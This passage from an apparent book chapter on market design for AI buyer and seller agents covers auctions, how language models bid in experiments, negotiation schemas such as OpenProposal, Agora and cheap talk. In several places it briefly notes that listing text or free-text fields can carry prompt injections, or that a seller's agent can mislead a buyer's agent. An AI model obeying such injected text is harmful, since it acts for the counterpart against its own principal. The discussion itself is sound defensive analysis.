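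The description of the item is harder to remove. A buyer agent can compare $80 with its limit only if it knows what the camera is worth to its principal, and much of what it knows comes from the seller's listing. If the seller hides a cracked lens, the agent may accept a price it should have refused. The listing's text can also contain a prompt injection.

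## Auctions in place of bargaining

A posted price works well only if whoever sets it knows what price to post. An auction lets competing agents set the price instead. Suppose three sellers have the camera. It cost seller A $60, seller B $68 and seller C $75, and the buyer will still pay up to $100. In a procurement auction, each seller's agent submits one sealed ask, and the lowest ask wins. Under second-price rules, the winner receives the second-lowest ask. If each agent asks for its seller's cost, A sells the camera for $68. The buyer's principal gains $32 and A gains $8, which add up to the whole $40 surplus.

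When the agents bargained by chat, the buyer agent said it had seen the same model for less, and the seller agent couldn't tell whether this was true. In the auction, the cheaper alternative is seller B's ask, which is binding. The buyer agent doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the buyer pays $12 less than in the chat.

A's ask determines whether it wins, but not how much it receives. If A asks for $65, it still wins and still receives $68. If it asks for $70, B wins and A loses its $8 gain. Asking for less than cost doesn't help either. If B asked for $55, it would beat A but receive only A's $60 for a camera that cost it $68. In general, if a seller's cost is *c* and the lowest rival ask is *r*:

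```
r > c:  winning gains r − c, and asking for c wins
r < c:  winning loses c − r, and asking for c avoids winning
```

So asking for exactly its cost is always a best move for a seller, which makes the auction strategy-proof for the sellers but not for the buyer, who has to announce a ceiling. With a ceiling of $65, A would still have sold, but for $65. With a ceiling of $55, nobody would have sold. If there is only one seller, the ceiling is a posted price.

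Under first-price rules, the winner receives its own ask, so each seller has to shade it by adding a margin to its cost, as in the earlier freight example. The best margin depends on the competition. If each seller knows that it has two rivals, and that their costs are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the equilibrium is:

```
ask = c + (100 − c) / 3
```

The asks are then $73.33, $78.67 and $83.33, so A wins again but the buyer pays $73.33. Averaged over all possible costs, the buyer pays the same under both rules, because each seller asks for the average value the second-lowest cost would have if that seller's own cost were the lowest.

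Even in equilibrium, a first-price auction can choose the wrong winner, because some bidders bid further below their true values than others. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, explain that in the worst case such an auction achieves 63% of the best possible welfare, or 86.5% if bidders' values are independent. In their simulated market, where 110 language models competed to answer more than 30,000 prompts, the auctions achieved 99.2%.

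Welfare losses were larger when competition was weak. When one strong model faced three weaker specialists, the winner bid 29% below its value on average, and the market lost 5.1% of welfare in an equilibrium chosen to be bad. In a similar group with two strong models, the loss was 0.8%. An algorithm calculated all these bids, so the results do not show that language models would bid as well on their own.

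First-price rules also require less trust, because a winner can see that it was paid what it asked. Under second-price rules, A has to trust that the second-lowest ask was $68.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

William Vickrey analyzed the second-price auction in 1961, but economists largely ignored the work for a decade, according to Ausubel and Milgrom (2006) in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves later extended the idea to more complicated allocations. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, each agent reports what every outcome is worth to it. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each agent for the effect of its presence on the others:

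```
payment by i = (highest total the others could get without i)
               − (total the others get in the chosen outcome)
```

In the procurement auction, the others could get $32 without A, because B would supply the camera. With A, they get a camera worth $100. A's payment is therefore $32 − $100 = −$68, so A receives $68.

An agent can do no better than report truthfully, because its gain is its own value minus this payment. That gain equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount the agent cannot affect. Each agent therefore wants the auctioneer to find the outcome with the highest true total, and a false report cannot help the auctioneer find it but may prevent it from doing so.

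The rule has weaknesses when some bidders want several items together. Suppose a shop auctions a camera and a lens. A studio would pay $100 for the pair but nothing for either alone. A student would pay $80 for the camera, and a collector would pay $60 for the lens. The student and the collector win because their values total $140. Without the student, the other bidders could get $100 of value, because the studio would win the pair. With the student, they get $60, the collector's value for the lens. The student pays the $40 difference, and the collector pays $20 by the same calculation. The shop therefore receives only $60, although the studio would have paid $100.

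The shop receives $60, although the studio was willing to pay $100. Low revenue is one of four weaknesses that Ausubel and Milgrom list. Another is that an extra bidder can reduce revenue. Without the collector, the studio would have won and paid $80. Losing bidders can also collude. If the camera were worth only $45 to the student and the lens only $30 to the collector, the studio would win. But if the student and the collector each bid $100, they would get both items and pay nothing. A single buyer with two accounts could do the same. These problems do not arise when every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but the studio does not.

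VCG can also require a subsidy in two-sided trade. The $40 shortfall in the one-seller camera sale came from this rule. With three sellers, the buyer still pays $60, but competition from B reduces the amount A receives from $100 to $68, which reduces the shortfall to $8.

### McAfee's double auction

In 1992, McAfee described a strategy-proof double auction that never needs a subsidy. Each buyer wants one item and each seller has one. It works like this:

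1. Rank the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, and pair them in order.
2. Count the pairs in which the bid is at least as high as the ask. Call this number *k*.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the bid and the ask in pair *k* + 1. If this price is acceptable to both traders in pair *k*, the first *k* pairs all trade at it.
4. Otherwise, pair *k* does not trade. The remaining buyers each pay the excluded buyer's bid, and the remaining sellers each receive the excluded seller's ask.

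Suppose buyers with limits of $100, $90 and $72 meet sellers A, B and C. Two pairs should trade. The midpoint between the third pair's limits is $73.50. The $90 buyer and seller B can both accept that price, so two cameras sell at $73.50 each and the traders get the whole $62 surplus.

If the third buyer's limit were $30, the midpoint would be $52.50, which is below B's cost. The $90 buyer and B would then not trade, the $100 buyer would pay $90, and A would receive $68. The auction's operator would keep the $22 difference, and the lost trade would waste another $22.

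No trader's own report sets the price it pays or receives, so a trader loses nothing by reporting honestly. The drawback is that the auction sometimes gives up its least valuable trade and leaves money with the operator. The lost trade is worth at most 1% of the surplus when there are 100 worthwhile trades, but all of it when there is only one.

### Why people bid better with a clock

A strategy-proof auction helps only if bidders follow the best strategy, and people often do not. In experiments with second-price auctions, they tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. They do better in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay in or drop out. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. In theory, this is equivalent to a sealed second-price auction, since the bidder with the highest value wins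 and pays the second-highest value.

In 2017, Shengwu Li explained the difference with a stricter standard called obvious strategy-proofness. Whenever a bidder could first abandon the best strategy, even the unluckiest result of sticking with it must match or beat the luckiest result of abandoning it.

Suppose a buyer has a limit of $100 and the clock is at $80. Leaving now would gain it nothing, and the worst outcome of staying until $100 is also to gain nothing, so staying is obviously safe. The choice between sealed bids of $100 and $90 is harder to judge, because the worst outcome of bidding $100 is to lose and gain nothing, while the best outcome of bidding $90 is to win at a very low price. Bidding $100 is still never worse, but to see this the buyer has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Li's survey of the subject, points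 out that Vickrey's own argument for the sealed auction relied on its equivalence to a rising one.

Li's explanation is probably incomplete. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses a replication by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which some people saw a clock but still submitted sealed bids. Obvious strategy-proofness predicts that the clock wouldn't help, but it removed about half the difference between the two formats. Seeing rivals leave also helped, while bidding step by step had no significant effect by itself. A better display may therefore provide some of the benefit without a new protocol.

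The seller also gains nothing by breaking the rules of a clock auction, according to *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022). In a sealed second-price auction, a seller could invent a bid just below the winner's. But clock auctions are limited when there are several items because, as *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) notes, no obviously strategy-proof protocol can always find the best allocation, even if each bidder's value for a set is simply the sum of its values for the items.

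### How language models bid

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in auctions where all three bidders used the same model. They measured the average distance between actual bids and the bids that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. For comparison, they used published experiments to reconstruct figures for human bidders.

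| Bidders | First-price | Second-price | Second-price, related values | Clock, exits visible, related values | Clock, exits hidden, related values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 5.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 8.0% | – | 1.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | – | – |
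| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.1% | – | – |

A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids. "Related values" means the bidders' values had a common component, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals' values to be high too.

The auction formats that are easier for people were also easier for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models often made different mistakes. In the basic second-price auction, people who err usually bid too much, while 81% of GPT-4o's errors were underbids.

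GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions but recorded no bids in the clock auctions. It stated the best strategy but never completed the tick-by-tick procedure. An agent can therefore understand an auction and still fail if it doesn't send the moves the protocol requires.

To find out why models underbid, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared their bids with the short plans they wrote beforehand. Values ranged from $0 to $49. These are the average differences between bid and value:

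| Model | Sealed second-price | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Many of the plans used first-price reasoning, such as bidding just below the item's value to leave a profit. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of the item's value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

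A prompt that spelled out what happens after winning and after losing reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.29. Asking the models to consider what their rivals would do increased it from $3.16 to $3.93. The best bid in a strategy-proof auction doesn't depend on what rivals do, but this prompt made the models bid even further below their true values.

Newer models usually get this right, but the wording can still matter. Under the standard description, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the best bid by an average of 3 cents. When Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rule to call the highest rival bid the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, because it often derived the best bid for a first-price auction instead. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, one model bid its exact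 value in every trial and another did so in 3.3% of trials, although the right bidder always won.

First-price rules require more calculation, and a model can calculate correctly but still choose the wrong bid. In a task where bidders paid their own bids, *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small reasoning models passed over the best bid even when they had ranked it first in their reasoning. When they chose wrongly, they tended to pick the highest bid available.

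In a second-price or clock auction, a principal can avoid most of these errors by having ordinary code bid the principal's limit. The principal would then need the language model only to work out what the item is worth. In a first-price auction, the code would also need an estimate of what rivals will bid.

### When an auction beats negotiation

Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, asked whether a seller should prefer more bargaining power or one more bidder. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller, and its value to each buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. With one buyer, the seller's best option is a firm offer of $50, which earns $25 on average. With two buyers in a rising auction with no minimum price, the seller receives the lower of their values, which averages $33.33.

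They proved that this holds for any number of bidders. The proof uses marginal revenue, which in this example is twice the buyer's value minus $100. The seller's average revenue is:

```
best negotiation with buyer 1:  average of max(MR1, 0)
auction with buyers 1 and 2:    average of max(MR1, MR2)
```

Marginal revenue averages zero across all possible buyers, since a seller that charged nothing would sell to everyone and earn nothing. Replacing the 0 with MR2 therefore can't lower the seller's average revenue, because the seller benefits when MR2 is high and can still take MR1 when MR2 is low.

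The result assumes that bidders' values come from the same distribution and that marginal revenue rises with a bidder's value. The extra bidder must also be serious, meaning that it values the item at least as much as the seller does. The auction and the negotiation break even when the chance that the second bidder is serious is 75%. At 60%, the auction would earn $20 on average, less than the negotiation would.

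Bulow and Klemperer note that competition lowers prices in procurement too. For a principal buying a standard product, inviting another serious seller may be worth more than paying for a better negotiating model. Bulow and Klemperer also advise sellers not to give up competition in exchange for a better negotiated price. Paramount's board defended its 1993 agreement with Viacom as such an exchange. The terms discouraged a rival bid from QVC, and the Delaware courts sided with QVC.

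But their result is about averages, and a particular auction with few bidders can go badly for the buyer. If A's only rival has a cost of $95, A receives $95 under second-price rules, whereas equally patient agents taking turns making offers would agree on about $80. The buyer could set a lower ceiling but would then risk losing the sale.

Auctions are also less suitable when the buyer can't specify exactly what it wants. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) studied private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and suggests that auctions may work poorly for complex projects, incomplete contract designs and jobs with few available bidders. The study looked at what influenced buyers' choice between auctions and negotiation, so it is only indirect evidence about which method produced better results. A plausible reason for the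 pattern is that a builder can win with a low bid on an incomplete design, then charge heavily for changes after the other bidders have gone.

Quality causes a similar problem even in a simple sale. Suppose C's camera is nearly new and worth $120 to the buyer. Buying it would create a surplus of $45, but A would still win an auction on price alone, for a surplus of only $40. The buyer could add a field for the camera's condition and adjust the asks for it, but only if it knows beforehand which differences matter and can check what the sellers enter.

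## What a fixed list of issues cannot express

Agents using a schema with only a price field cannot capture the gain from faster delivery. Suppose fast delivery is worth $15 to the camera's buyer and costs the seller $5. Adding a delivery field then raises the available surplus from $40 to $50, so agents limited to price miss a fifth of it, however well they bargain. At $90 with fast delivery, each principal gains $25, compared with $20 at $80 without it.

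Now suppose the buyer wants the camera for a wedding on Saturday that has a 20% chance of falling through. The camera is worth $120 to the buyer if the wedding takes place and $20 if it doesn't, which averages to $100. The seller could resell a returned camera for $55. A right to return it if the wedding falls through would therefore add $35 one time in five, or $7 on average, and raise the surplus to $57. But the schema's writers didn't anticipate this case, so the agents can't offer a right of return, however many prices and delivery options they exchange.

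### Four kinds of loss

A schema can leave out four kinds of information:

| What is missing | Example | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| An issue | The schema has no delivery field | $10 |
| A combination | The buyer wants a lens only if it also gets the adapter | $20 |
| A condition on a future event | The buyer can return the camera if the wedding falls through | $7 |
| A reason | The buyer wants to film a two-hour play, and this camera overheats | $120 |

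A missing issue is the easiest to fix, because the schema's author can add a field.

Combinations of items are harder to express. The lens and adapter cost the seller $10 each, and the buyer values the pair at $40 but neither item alone. If the agents negotiate each item separately with binding offers, the buyer might get the lens for $15 and then face a price of $39 for the adapter. Paying would be better than keeping a useless lens, but the buyer would have spent $54 on a pair worth $40. Economists call this the exposure problem. A cautious buyer avoids it by not bidding for either item, which loses the $20 gain the trade would have produced.

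If a deal depends on a future event, someone has to check whether that event happened. A schema could instead let the buyer return the camera for any reason, but then the buyer could photograph the wedding on Saturday and send the camera back on Monday.

In the last row, the buyer wants the wrong product. It thinks the camera is worth $100, but the camera overheats after half an hour, so it is worth only $20 to the buyer. If the agents trade at $80, the seller gains $20 and the buyer loses $60, so the real surplus is −$40. The seller also has a camcorder that cost it $30 and would be worth $110 to the buyer. Selling the camcorder instead would produce a surplus of $80, which is $120 more. Even if the camcorder had its own field, the buyer would have no reason to choose it until it learned about the overheating.

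### Measuring expressiveness

In *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm (2008) measured how much a protocol lets an agent express by counting the different ways the agent can affect the outcome. They called this number the maximum impact dimension.

For example, suppose the camera sale always produces a surplus of $40 before delivery. Fast delivery is equally likely to be worth $0, $15 or $30 to the buyer, and equally likely to cost the seller $5 or $20. The seller can report its cost. An ideal protocol would then need a different delivery plan for each kind of buyer:

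```
worth $0:    never use fast delivery
worth $15:   use it only if it costs $5
worth $30:   always use it
```

If the buyer can't say anything about delivery, the protocol has to use one plan for all buyers. The best single plan is fast delivery whenever it costs $5, which adds $5 to the average surplus. A yes-or-no box gives the buyer two plans to choose from, and a field for the dollar value of fast delivery gives it all three:

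| What the buyer can enter about delivery | Plans available | Highest average surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $45.00 | 95% |
| Yes or no | 2 | $46.67 | 98% |
| A dollar value | 3 | $47.50 | 100% |

Benisch and colleagues proved an upper limit on the average efficiency of any protocol in its best equilibrium that depends only on how much the agents can express. For any distribution of preferences, the limit rises with each increase in what the agents can express until it reaches full efficiency. The steps in the camera example are small because the camera is worth selling with either kind of delivery. In other cases, a small increase in expressiveness can raise the limit by an arbitrarily large amount. They also concluded that a broad class of auctions for several items can be arbitrarily inefficient if bidders have private information but can't make rich package bids.

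Benisch and colleagues calculated this upper limit by assuming that agents choose their messages to maximize the total surplus. Self-interested agents may achieve less. For example, a buyer might understate the value of fast delivery to get a lower price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also still applies when fields are added, so private reservation prices would still cause some mutually beneficial trades to fail.

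The right small addition can recover most of the loss. In *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm proved that the auction Google and other search engines used to sell ad positions could be arbitrarily inefficient. Advertisers entered a single bid that applied to every position on the page, although some cared mainly about the top and others preferred the middle. In simulations, letting advertisers enter a second bid for the premium positions removed nearly all of the loss.

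But more expressive protocols are not always better. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-expressiveness tradeoffs in mechanism design*, point out that restricting the messages agents can send can sometimes help, for example by ruling out bad equilibria. Capping asks at $90 would remove the double auction's no-trade equilibrium, because a buyer with a limit of $100 could then bid $90 and gain $10. The cap would also shut out any seller that values its camera at more than $90.

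### Bidding on packages

An agent can avoid the exposure problem by bidding $40 on the lens and adapter as a package. Bidding languages are rules for combining such bids. The two basic ones are OR and XOR.

With OR, the auctioneer can accept any of an agent's bids that don't overlap. A buyer could bid $80 for a camera OR $30 for a tripod and win either or both. OR doesn't work if the buyer needs only one of two cameras, because it could end up paying for both. With XOR, the auctioneer can accept at most one of the bids, so the buyer can safely bid $100 for seller A's camera XOR $120 for seller C's newer one.

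XOR can express any set of preferences over packages, but the list of bids can become very long. A buyer that wants ten unrelated accessories needs only ten OR bids, but 1,023 XOR bids, one for every possible combination. One solution is to use OR bids with an imaginary item, such as a voucher. If the buyer includes the same voucher in its bids for both cameras, the auctioneer can accept only one of those bids because there is only one voucher. The buyer can still bid for the accessories separately.

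These shortcuts work only when preferences have a convenient pattern. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved in 2006 that no protocol can avoid long messages in every case. Any exchange that finds the best way to divide a set of items must also reveal prices that support that division. With two agents and *L* items, this means a price for every possible package:

```
number of packages = 2^L − 1
     10 items:              1,023
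     30 items:      1,073,741,823
```

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. Nisan and Segal showed that with arbitrary preferences, agents need an exponential amount of communication even to guarantee more of the surplus than they would get by auctioning everything as one bundle.

Their result applies to every form of communication, including English. A buyer agent can write "I want lenses only with adapters that fit" in one sentence because its preferences follow a pattern. A designer who knows the pattern can add it to a bidding language. Free text has an advantage when the designer didn't expect the pattern, because the agent can still describe it.

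Once the bids are in, the auctioneer has to find the compatible set with the highest total value. This problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of bids. With 100 bids, there are more than 10^30 possible sets, although good search methods rule out most of them without checking each one. Under VCG rules, the auctioneer also has to solve the problem again for each winner, leaving out that winner's bids, to work out what the winner pays.

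### Richer bids in procurement

Narahari and Dayama's survey of package auctions describes them as very useful in procurement, logistics and other fields. The largest body of experience comes from CombineNet, a company founded by Sandholm, who had earlier adapted Contract Net for freight companies. According to Sourcing Innovation's *Category Archives*, CombineNet let suppliers offer volume discounts, packages and if-then conditions. For example, a trucking company could offer a lower price on a route if it also won the return trip.

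Sandholm (2008), in *Expressiveness in mechanisms and its relation to efficiency*, reported that companies had bought more than $40 billion of goods and services this way and saved more than $5 billion, or about an eighth. Procter & Gamble, one of the customers, bought over $3 billion of goods and services through the system in two and a half years, with recommended savings of $294.8 million, or 9.6%, according to *Changing the Game in Strategic Sourcing at Procter & Gamble*. P&G could also state its own constraints and preferences, and an optimizer matched them with the suppliers' offers.

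These auctions show that computers can choose winners from rich bids at commercial scale, even though the general problem is NP-hard. They are weaker evidence of how much the richer bids saved. A company that moves from ordinary purchasing to a large auction also gets more competition and a better optimizer, and the reported savings don't separate these effects. "Recommended" savings may also differ from what P&G actually saved. Sandholm had a commercial interest in the results, and Sourcing Innovation, a trade blog, complained that CombineNet was overhyping expressive bidding.

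Even these bids used categories that someone had defined in advance. A supplier could make its price depend on winning another route because the system had a way to express that. If it knew that P&G could avoid a shipment by changing its packaging, it would need some other way to tell P&G.

### Exchanging reasons

Researchers in the 1990s tried to give agents a formal way to explain their positions. In argumentation-based negotiation, an agent can attach a reason to an offer or a refusal, and its counterpart can challenge that reason. In a well-known example by Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, one agent needs a nail to hang a picture, and another has a nail but plans to use it to hang a mirror. If they could only exchange offers, the second agent would keep refusing. Once it explains that it needs the nail for the mirror, the first can point out that a screw would also work and offer one in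 exchange.

The argument changes what the second agent wants, because that agent no longer needs the nail. The camcorder sale could work the same way. If the buyer says it wants to film a two-hour play, the seller can explain that the camera will overheat and offer the camcorder for $70, and each side gains $40. Other researchers designed agents that could also make threats, promise rewards or remind each other of past promises.

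To exchange arguments, each agent needs a formal model of its own goals and beliefs, in terms its counterpart understands. It also has to find arguments, choose which ones to use and judge those it receives. Deciding whether an argument survives all the counterarguments can be NP-hard. Jennings and colleagues warned in 2001 that all this adds considerable overhead to a negotiation.

Language models remove much of this work because they can write and read reasons without a formal logic, but they don't make the reasons trustworthy. A seller with no camcorder gains $20 by selling the camera for $80 and nothing by admitting that it overheats. A seller that wants to get rid of a camcorder could invent the problem. The buyer's agent needs a way to check the claim, such as the manufacturer's specifications, and if it has one, it may not need the seller's explanation.

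Some reasons can become typed messages. The drones in the study by Vente and colleagues could use one field to rule out a value permanently, so that the counterpart would stop asking for it, but they could not use that field to explain why. A camera schema could include a "purpose" field with a list of uses. This would help only if the purpose is on the list and the seller answers honestly.

### OpenProposal

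OpenProposal, a draft standard for AI agents that buy and sell ad space, shows what a real schema can cover. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for digital advertising, published it in September 2026. *IAB Tech Lab gives industry until October 22 to weigh in* (Rijo, 2026) explains that advertising already had standards for auctions and for carrying out a deal, but not for the stage between a buyer's request for proposals and its commitment to buy. People handled that stage by hand, and a media team might have time to read proposals from only 10 or 20 publishers.

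According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenProposal*, the draft has 71 fields under 11 headings. They describe the ad space, the audience, the requirements for the ads, targeting options, prices, guarantees, and how the parties will carry out and settle the purchase. Each field has one of seven markers that show who can change it. The last column gives an equivalent from the camera sale:

| Marker | Who can change the field | Camera equivalent |
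|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Nobody, after creation | The serial number |
| Seller-set | The seller, before agreement | The list price |
| Selectable | The buyer, from the seller's options | Standard or fast delivery |
| Settable | The buyer, within the seller's limits | A delivery date next week |
| Supplied | The buyer, using its own data | The shipping address |
| Requestable | The buyer asks and the seller must agree | A longer warranty than usual |
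| Derived | Nobody directly, as it depends on other fields | The total price |

The seller needs to reply on only three fields: the due date for materials, the hold status and the guaranteed metrics, such as the share of ads that people can see. The buyer's agent can settle the rest by itself. Bedrock, an ad technology company, described the result as a menu that lets the buyer know its final price before contacting the seller. This is closer to a posted price with options than to bargaining.

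A menu handles known issues well. If fast delivery is a selectable option with a $10 surcharge, the camera's buyer will choose it, and the agents will get the full $50 surplus without exchanging counter-offers. The draft also covers one kind of future event, with a field for what the seller owes if it misses a guaranteed metric. The field is there because advertisers have long experience with such shortfalls.

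Each line item, the unit a buyer can buy, must be self-contained so that an agent doesn't misread a price set elsewhere in the proposal. This probably makes it harder for a buyer to say that it wants one item only if it can also get another. A buyer can still send a brief asking for a custom proposal, but the seller has to answer in the same format.

The draft also lets a seller add a plain-language description and lists of what the offer is and isn't suitable for, but these are "never the basis for a match". The lists could warn a buyer about a problem such as overheating, if the seller chooses to mention it and the buyer's agent reads it.

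Other designers have drawn the line between fixed and negotiable fields differently. According to Google's *Viewable & negotiable fields in proposal line items*, buyers in the company's ad-selling system can see an item's name and type but can't negotiate either, and they never see some settings.

IAB Tech Lab hopes for more competition, since agents could compare proposals from hundreds of publishers. That could be worth more than the surplus lost to missing fields. Two extra sellers saved the camera's buyer $12 in the procurement auction, while the right of return was worth only $7. But OpenProposal was still a draft in October 2026, and developers were told in its repository not to build production systems that depended on its stability, so it offers no evidence yet about actual deals.

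### Adding fields later

Designers can add a field once they notice that one is missing. IAB Tech Lab has done this with the set of agent protocols that includes OpenProposal. Version 2.3 added a field for the source of a price because, as PPC Land reported, buying agents could make up bid prices when they had no real market data. A new field helps later negotiations, but it would come too late for the camera's buyer, which needs its right of return before Saturday.

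An extension field is faster, because the agents can use it without waiting for a new version of the schema. OpenRTB, the standard for real-time ad auctions, lets companies put their own fields inside an object called "ext". The camera's buyer could do the same:

```
{ "type": "offer", "task_id": "camera-1", "turn": 6,
  "price": 88, "delivery": "fast",
  "ext": { "return_if_event_cancelled": "2026-12-12" } }
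```

If the seller's agent doesn't recognize the extension, it may ignore the extension and accept the offer. The buyer then thinks it can return the $88 camera, but the seller doesn't know it agreed to that. The protocol could prevent this by making agents reject any offer with an extension they don't understand. The buyer would then know its offer had been rejected, but it would still have no right of return.

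Extensions also tend to multiply. AdExchanger reported that companies' own OpenRTB extensions, such as those for ad creative, varied between exchanges, and IAB Tech Lab proposed replacing them with standard fields in version 3.0. New versions need coordination too. The *Release notes* for AdCP, another advertising protocol, tell agents to check which versions the other side supports before sending any field introduced in version 3.1. Free text in an extension also brings back the risk of prompt injection.

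### Agreeing on a schema first

Language models could instead write a schema for each kind of deal. In 2024, Samuele Marro and colleagues described Agora, a system in which agents start in ordinary language and move to a structured protocol once they have the same kind of exchange often enough. One agent proposes a plain-text description of the protocol, and the other can accept it. A hash of the text, a short string calculated from its contents, lets both agents confirm they are using the same version. The agents' models then write code to handle the messages, so later exchanges don't need a model.

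In a test with 100 agents, Agora reduced the cost of using language models from about $36 to less than $8. The savings came from agents writing a protocol once and using it many times. The test did not measure the quality of deals between agents with opposing interests.

For the camera sale, the agents could add a right of return before anyone names a price. But they would have to discuss it in free text, where the seller's agent could mislead the buyer's agent or inject instructions. Proposing a field also reveals information. A buyer that asks for a field about cancelled weddings tells the seller that it needs the camera by a certain date, and a seller that guesses how much this matters can charge more for fast delivery.

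A principal could reduce both risks by having a separate model, which doesn't know the reservation price, agree on the schema. That model could not reveal the price, though it might still accept a bad schema. Alternatively, the agents could exchange only the hashes of protocols that others have already published and reviewed. Neither agent would then read the other's prose, but they could use the wedding clause only if somebody had already written one.

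### Language between principal and agent only

A principal can talk freely to its own agent even if that agent sends only structured bids. This is useful because most people can't easily state what dozens of packages are worth to them. Earlier software asked bidders precise questions, such as whether they would prefer one package to another at given prices, and there could be so many that answering them was exhausting.

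In 2025, David Huang and colleagues tested language models as go-betweens in package auctions. The model asks the bidder questions in ordinary language, estimates what different packages are worth to that bidder, and gives the estimates to the auction. Their best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with about a fifth as many questions as a classical method. Language models also played the bidders, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with people, who may be vague or change their minds.

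This arrangement is a strong reply to the argument that typed offers waste information, because the counterpart never speaks to the agent. The buyer can tell its agent that it wants to film a two-hour play, and the agent can look up the camera's specifications and buy a camcorder instead. The agent needs no sales talk to do this, although it might miss a fault that only the seller knows about.

However, it can't make up for a missing field. If the buyer mentions the wedding, its agent can account for the risk when setting its bid. But if the schema has no right of return and the wedding falls through, the buyer keeps a camera it values at $20, which the seller could have resold for $55.

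## What conversation adds when people bargain

A principal can tell its agent everything it knows, but the agent will still lack facts that only the other side knows. People usually learn those by talking to each other. Economic theory suggests that such talk should achieve little when the two sides' interests conflict, but in experiments, people who can talk often do better than the theory allows.

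### Why a listener might ignore talk

Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that it is always rational to treat cheap talk as meaningless if everyone else does. If the camera's seller ignores whatever the buyer says, the buyer has no reason to say anything informative, and the seller then has no reason to listen. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when both sides would benefit from honest talk.

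A statement is credible if the speaker would want the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. "I need the lens for portraits" passes this test, because a buyer who lies about it gets the wrong lens. "I can't pay more than $70" fails, because every buyer would like the seller to believe it.

*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives an example in which honest talk would help both sides but cannot last. The buyer values an item at $100 with probability 5%, $50 with probability 30% and $10 otherwise. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40% and zero otherwise. Without talk, the seller does best by asking for $50 at either cost.

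Suppose the buyer says "B" if its value is $50 and "A" if its value is $100 or $10. After "B", the seller asks for $50. After "A", a seller with a cost of $40 asks for $100, and a seller with no cost asks for $10. Every worthwhile trade then happens, the average surplus rises from $14.40 to $18.30, and both sides gain. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and $24 on average by saying "A". The seller should expect that buyer to say "A", so it should ignore both messages.

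Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser proved a result about a buyer and seller who talk about a single item before the seller posts a price. However many messages they exchange, there is always an equilibrium with uninformative messages that gives each side the same expected gains as their conversation would.

### When talk is credible

Talk can be informative if it affects whether the parties bargain at all. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a model in which a buyer and a seller each say whether they are keen to trade before both submit sealed prices. If neither is keen, they do not trade. A buyer that says it is keen has a better chance of a deal but can expect a worse price.

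To see why some buyers would admit to being keen, suppose that "keen" leads to a sale 90% of the time at $85, while "not keen" leads to a sale 50% of the time at $75:

| Buyer's limit | Average gain from "keen" | Average gain from "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.9 × $15 = $13.50 | 0.5 × $25 = $12.50 |
| $90 | 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 | 0.5 × $15 = $7.50 |

Both buyers have a self-interested reason to tell the truth about how keen they are. The buyer with the higher limit has more to lose if the sale fails, so it says "keen". The other buyer cares more about the price, so it does not say so.

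eBay sellers seem to make a similar trade-off when they choose round prices. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to signal that they would accept less to sell quickly. A price field can therefore carry cheap talk too.

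Talk can also help when the buyer cares which version of a product it gets. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a dealer has one car, which cost $30, and the buyer doesn't yet know whether it is red or blue. Half of buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for their favorite color and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favorite and $46 for the other.

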